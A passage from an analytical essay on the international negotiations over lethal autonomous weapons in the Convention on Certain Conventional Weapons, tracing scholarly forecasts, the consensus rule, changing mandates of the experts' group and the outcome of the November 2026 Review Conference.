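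The argument about casualties is the weakest of the three, because states banned blinding lasers without large numbers of victims. Horowitz and Macdonald answer that autonomous weapons are a much broader category than blinding lasers, so the argument again depends on definitions. They call military usefulness "potentially most important", and it best explains which states resist. Changing forums would not remove this problem, since a government that expects to need a weapon can refuse to join any treaty restricting it.

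Rosert and Sauer reach a similar conclusion but want the campaign to succeed. Sauer belongs to ICRAC and was part of the campaign's delegation in April 2016. They think the campaign is good at educating governments, recruiting allies and drawing attention, but they criticize its argument and its choice of institution.

Rosert and Sauer's main objection to the campaigners' argument is that autonomy is a function, not a type of weapon. Engineers can add it to almost any system, in degrees that vary with the task, and an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely controlled one. Unlike mines and lasers, autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury, so campaigners have no equivalent of the photographs of mine victims. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention but makes the weapons sound like science fiction. Better technology could also undermine the claim that machines cannot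 tell civilians from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer would base the case on human dignity and call for a legal duty to keep human control instead of a ban.

They considered it too early to leave the CCW. No state had taken the role that Canada and Norway played in the earlier treaties, and both had been relatively quiet. They estimated that a new norm needs the support of about a third of all states, including influential ones, and counted only 30 parties in favour of a ban. Their own history of cluster munitions suggests that the number matters less, since only 25 states backed the declaration that Sweden presented at the end of the 2006 conference and Norway went ahead anyway. But those 25 included several European middle powers, while Austria was the only EU member among the 30.

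Parts of this analysis are now out of date. By 2022 more than 70 states considered a new treaty necessary, according to Human Rights Watch, although not all of them supported a complete ban. Rosert and Sauer described a GGE that could only discuss and report, but in 2023 the parties asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as Reaching Critical Will reported. Campaigners have also adopted much of the advice about human control. The treaty that Human Rights Watch proposed in 2022 would ban systems that inherently lack human control, ban those that target people, and regulate the rest. The analysis also predates the move by supporters of a treaty to the UN General Assembly. It is still difficult to define which weapons count as autonomous.

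### Why the campaigners stayed

In 2013, just after the CCW took up the subject, Carpenter warned on the blog Duck of Minerva that the consensus rule made it easy to weaken new norms and that NGOs might take their cause elsewhere. The NGOs did not leave, and after the 2021 Review Conference she asked why. Campaigners had abandoned the CCW after one failed conference on landmines, in 1996, and one on cluster munitions, in 2006, but they had stayed through two on autonomous weapons.

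Part of her answer is that campaigners never expected to persuade the states that could block a treaty. They went to Geneva to find sympathetic governments, get to know diplomats and test their arguments, and a visible failure would help them recruit a state to lead a separate process. She also suggests that this took longer than before because the pandemic disrupted the informal contacts on which campaigns depend, the harm from autonomous weapons was speculative, no great power led the effort, and activists disagreed about what exactly was wrong with the weapons.

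The pandemic came too late to explain why campaigners stayed with the CCW in 2016. Carpenter describes that year's result as similar to the one in 2021, but the 2016 conference had just created the formal group that campaigners asked for, so they had less reason to leave than in 1996 or 2006, when the CCW refused them what they wanted. In June 2016, before the conference, the campaign had said that it might look for another forum if the conference did not continue the work substantially. In August, Human Rights Watch (2016) still described the conference as a chance to show "the relevance and the importance of the CCW".

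Carpenter was also too confident about what would come next. She expected governments to meet on a treaty within five years, outside Geneva. The GGE met in Geneva again within months, and the Seventh Review Conference was scheduled there for November 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Seventh CCW Review Conference*.

### A separate treaty or a vote in the CCW

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic make the fullest case for moving negotiations out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They argue that earlier negotiations outside the convention worked because the participants shared a goal, set deadlines, could vote and included a wide range of states and NGOs. They think the possibility of a vote encourages compromise even if nobody calls one, and neither the landmine nor the cluster munitions negotiations came to a vote.

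States were asked to endorse the goals of the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty before taking full part in the final negotiations. This may have removed most of the opposition in advance, so it is hard to tell how much the voting rule contributed. A better example of voting is the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, negotiated through a process set up by the General Assembly. The Netherlands opposed the final text and could have blocked it under a consensus rule. But no nuclear-armed state took part, so the example also supports the defenders of consensus.

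All these comparisons rely on successful bans. None includes a campaign that left the CCW and then failed, so they cannot show how risky it is to leave. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that their method cannot rank the conditions for success by importance.

They prefer to stay and change how the CCW makes decisions. They write that it traditionally decides by consensus, but that the convention does not necessarily require this and the parties could in theory vote. The rules of procedure partly support this reading. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) mention neither consensus nor voting on decisions. Rule 34 only refers the conference to Article 8 of the convention, which covers amendments and new protocols. The Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva forum, has less freedom because the General Assembly explicitly required it to work by consensus,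 according to UNODA (2026).

The bodies that dealt with autonomous weapons had less freedom to vote. The mandate of the April 2016 meeting specified consensus, and the GGE's mandate for 2018, as reproduced by the United Nations, required it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". A vote would therefore have to take place at a Review Conference or a meeting of the parties, or under a new mandate.

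Changing the consensus rule would be difficult. Under the 2006 draft, a conference can amend its rules only by a decision, and by custom one objection is enough to stop a decision. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that in November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules unless the parties restricted observers, and the annual meeting had to continue informally. Since Russia was willing to do this over observers, it is unlikely to give up its veto.

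Even a successful vote would not bind the states that opposed it, because each party decides which new protocols to accept. A protocol adopted over Russian or American objections would leave much the same countries unbound as a treaty negotiated elsewhere. It would keep the subject in an established forum but could drive out the military powers whose presence is the main argument for negotiating there.

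## What the formal group inherited, 2017–2026

The formal group started with less time than planned. The Fifth Review Conference had scheduled ten days of meetings for 2017, but several governments had not paid their contributions to the convention's budget, and the August session never took place. The group first met on 13 November 2017 for five days, as long as the last informal meeting.

The GGE's first papers dealt with familiar subjects. Reaching Critical Will lists a Belgian paper on how to define LAWS and a joint Dutch and Swiss paper on weapon reviews. In their 2023 mandate, reproduced in a UNODA document, the parties told the GGE to adhere to the "agreed recommendations" of April 2016. They also kept the condition India had secured in 2013, that the work stay within the "objectives and purpose" of the convention.

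### From guiding principles to agreed elements

The group's first substantial agreement was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in November 2019. One requires humans to keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another repeats, almost word for word, the existing duty to review new weapons.

The principles refer to "human-machine interaction", which may happen at "various stages of the life cycle of a weapon", and do not mention meaningful human control. This wording left the disagreement of 2014 to 2016 unresolved. Israel could still argue that judgement at the design stage was enough, and other states could still ask for control over each attack.

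Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the GGE from 2024, tried again with a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as states commented on it. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a paper by him on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the American word "judgement" with the campaigners' word "control". Biontino had avoided both words in 2016.

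The GGE adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The fullest account of its contents is 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the UN documents. The GGE described LAWS as a combination of a weapon and technological components that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, and that may cause death. It excluded cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the moment of attack.

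This is the functional approach that the ICRC had suggested in 2015. The description does not require a machine to have anything like human understanding, so a government can no longer use it to argue that LAWS may never exist. It probably covers Israel's Harpy drone, since whoever launches a Harpy does not choose which radar it destroys. This is the closest states have come to a definition, but they may not all read it the same way. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?".

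The report also lists measures to help states comply with humanitarian law:

- Operate the weapons under responsible human command and control.
- Set suitable limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area.
- Make it possible, as far as feasible, to stop or disable the weapon.
- Guard against bias in data and AI models, and against operators trusting the machine too much.

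These are more specific than anything the informal meetings agreed. The ICRC still objected that the GGE had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law and had not agreed on what to prohibit or restrict, according to 日本時事新聞's summary of an ICRC working paper. The ICRC said two bans were missing, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict. The second had wide support but did not reach the final text.

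### Changing mandates under the same rule

The GGE's tasks became more ambitious over the years, while the consensus rule and the short sessions stayed.

| Decided in | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" | 4 or 5 days a year |
| 2016 | "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" | 10 days in 2017, of which 5 took place |
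| 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | 10 days in 2022 |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | 10 days a year for three years |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | 10 days a year for two years |

States first made a serious attempt to obtain a negotiating mandate at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Many states wanted to start work on a treaty, but several military powers, including India, Russia and the United States, would not agree. The parties renewed the GGE for another year to elaborate "possible measures", which could mean a treaty, a political declaration or a collection of good practices.

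The 2023 mandate was the first to mention an instrument and the first to last three years. Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch government text of a briefing by the GGE's chair, welcomed the longer period because it let the group focus on a tangible outcome. The parties had asked the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, but it took until September 2026.

In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the campaign's own research arm, Automated Decision Research, counted more than 70 states that held this view (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The original 42 also submitted their statement to the parties' annual meeting in November 2025, which lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will.

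### The General Assembly track

Supporters of a treaty meanwhile took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which also includes states that have never joined the CCW. In November 2023 the Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions.

A later resolution led to informal consultations, which opened on 12 May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists separate sessions on law, humanitarian concerns, security, technology and ethics. The Geneva meetings of 2014 to 2016 had covered much the same topics, but the speakers in 2025 were more senior and included the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC.

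On 29 October 2026 the First Committee called on the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, almost the same as three years earlier. But the United States, which had supported the 2023 resolution, now voted against, along with Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia. China abstained both times. The vote showed how isolated the opponents were, but the General Assembly could not give the GGE a new mandate, and two of the five opponents could use their position in Geneva to resist one.

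### The Seventh Review Conference

The decision fell to the Review Conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, with Julien Thöni of Switzerland presiding. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee dealing with the mandate, had circulated a draft on 23 October. Seven states wanted to go faster, and the United States wanted a different kind of document.

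| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

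The American working paper argued that states could revise a non-binding document more easily than a binding one as technology changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratifications. It added that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had demonstrated a need for new legal limits. France and the United Kingdom had made similar arguments ten years earlier. The seven states answered that the open questions should be negotiated rather than discussed for another round.

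Most of the participants wanted a binding treaty. By the middle of the week the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, had counted 98 states in favor (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The ICRC also said an overwhelming majority favored negotiations.

The bargaining took place in private. The most detailed account is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), published by the advocacy group Lex International. Russia blocked the agenda at the start of the week. By Thursday evening, the operative parts of Schialer's proposal were all in square brackets, which usually mean that states have not agreed on the wording. Some delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

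On Friday afternoon a new draft called for a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what this meant, since the CCW was already a framework treaty. Supporters of a treaty then settled for an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and later gave up the presumption too.

At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer included a promise of a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Delegates in the corridors said the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

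The parties adopted the weaker text that morning. The GGE is to produce an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to LAWS and how states should carry it out. It must also consider whether that law needs further development. In 2028 it will recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. The first session runs from 1 to 5 March 2027. The parties also approved one new permanent post in the convention's support unit and estimated the cost of ten days of meetings at $348,700.

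According to 日本時事新聞, the final document also records that the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and could not formally review the treaty. It does not name the states that objected.

### Russia and the United States

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in the headline, but the evidence against Russia is stronger. Løvold attributes the last two deletions to Russian objections alone, and describes a longer US effort to weaken the text, beginning with the GGE's report in September. Swissinfo also named the United States among the opponents of a negotiating mandate, in a report excerpted in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

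Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States "got what they had sought". This is truer of Russia than of the United States. The United States got the ten days a year it wanted and avoided a commitment to a treaty. But it had asked for five years and received two, and it had wanted an explicitly non-binding document, whereas a binding protocol remains possible. Neither country blocked the final decision. Russia had behaved in much the same way in December 2016.

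### Failure or limited advance

Campaigners and the ICRC considered the outcome a failure. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, spoke of "pushing the can down the road" in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had hoped for a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

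The Swiss foreign ministry called the same decision a significant step forward and thought it proved that progress was still possible despite geopolitical tensions, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). The ministry acknowledged that the consensus rule had prevented the binding mandate that most states wanted. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, praised a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty.

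Both sides had an interest in their verdict, because Switzerland had presided over the conference and the campaigners wanted a treaty. The favourable reading is right about the task, since the previous mandate was only for elements and the new one is for a complete text. The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" matters less for the daily work than the reactions suggest, because governments will still have to bargain over every sentence.

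The conference brought the parties closer to an agreed document, but did very little to make a binding one more likely. The critics are right that one state can still block a protocol, either by keeping the recommendation for it out of the GGE's report or by stopping the parties from acting on that recommendation in 2028. The majority also lost the reference to prohibitions and restrictions, so there is no assurance that the instrument will forbid anything.

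### How the forecasts of 2016 turned out

Vilmer made the most specific forecast in 2016. He expected no ban and thought a non-binding code of conduct was more likely. There is still no ban, and although no document is called a "code of conduct", the principles of 2019 and the elements of 2026 serve a similar purpose. The United States now openly wants an instrument of that kind. His forecast has been largely right so far, although the GGE could still recommend a protocol in 2028.

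Vilmer's other forecast, that support for a ban would shrink, had already failed by 2020. Comparing the 14 supporters of a ban in April 2016 with the 98 states of November 2026 would not measure the failure accurately, because the 14 wanted to prohibit LAWS altogether, whereas the 98 supported a legally binding instrument, which might ban some autonomous weapons and only regulate the others. News reports don't make this distinction clear. The swissinfo article, for instance, describes nearly 100 countries as favouring negotiations on a "legally binding ban".

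The 163 votes in the First Committee supported a call to negotiate, which a government can back without having decided how strict the rules should be. The later figures show that Vilmer underestimated the demand for new law, but not how many states would now accept a complete ban.

Sayler's *More of the Same* was a better guide to the procedure than to the substance. In 2026, as in 2016, states argued over a mandate until the last hours, removed the words that one delegation could not accept, and agreed to meet again. But they now had a common description of the weapons and a list of safeguards, neither of which they had when Sayler was writing.

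Campaigners had expected a formal group to produce a concrete result, and Human Rights Watch's 2015 timetable would have led to a finished treaty by 2018. Formal status did help, because governments have accepted the position set out in the 2026 elements, which they had not done with the earlier chairs' reports. But it did not remove any state's veto or give Russia and the United States a reason to want a treaty.

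The delay also weakened one of the main arguments for waiting. In April 2016, 16 states could say that autonomous weapons did not yet exist. By November 2026, according to activists cited by ABC News, armed forces in some conflicts had used drones that can strike targets independently, though not yet on a large scale.
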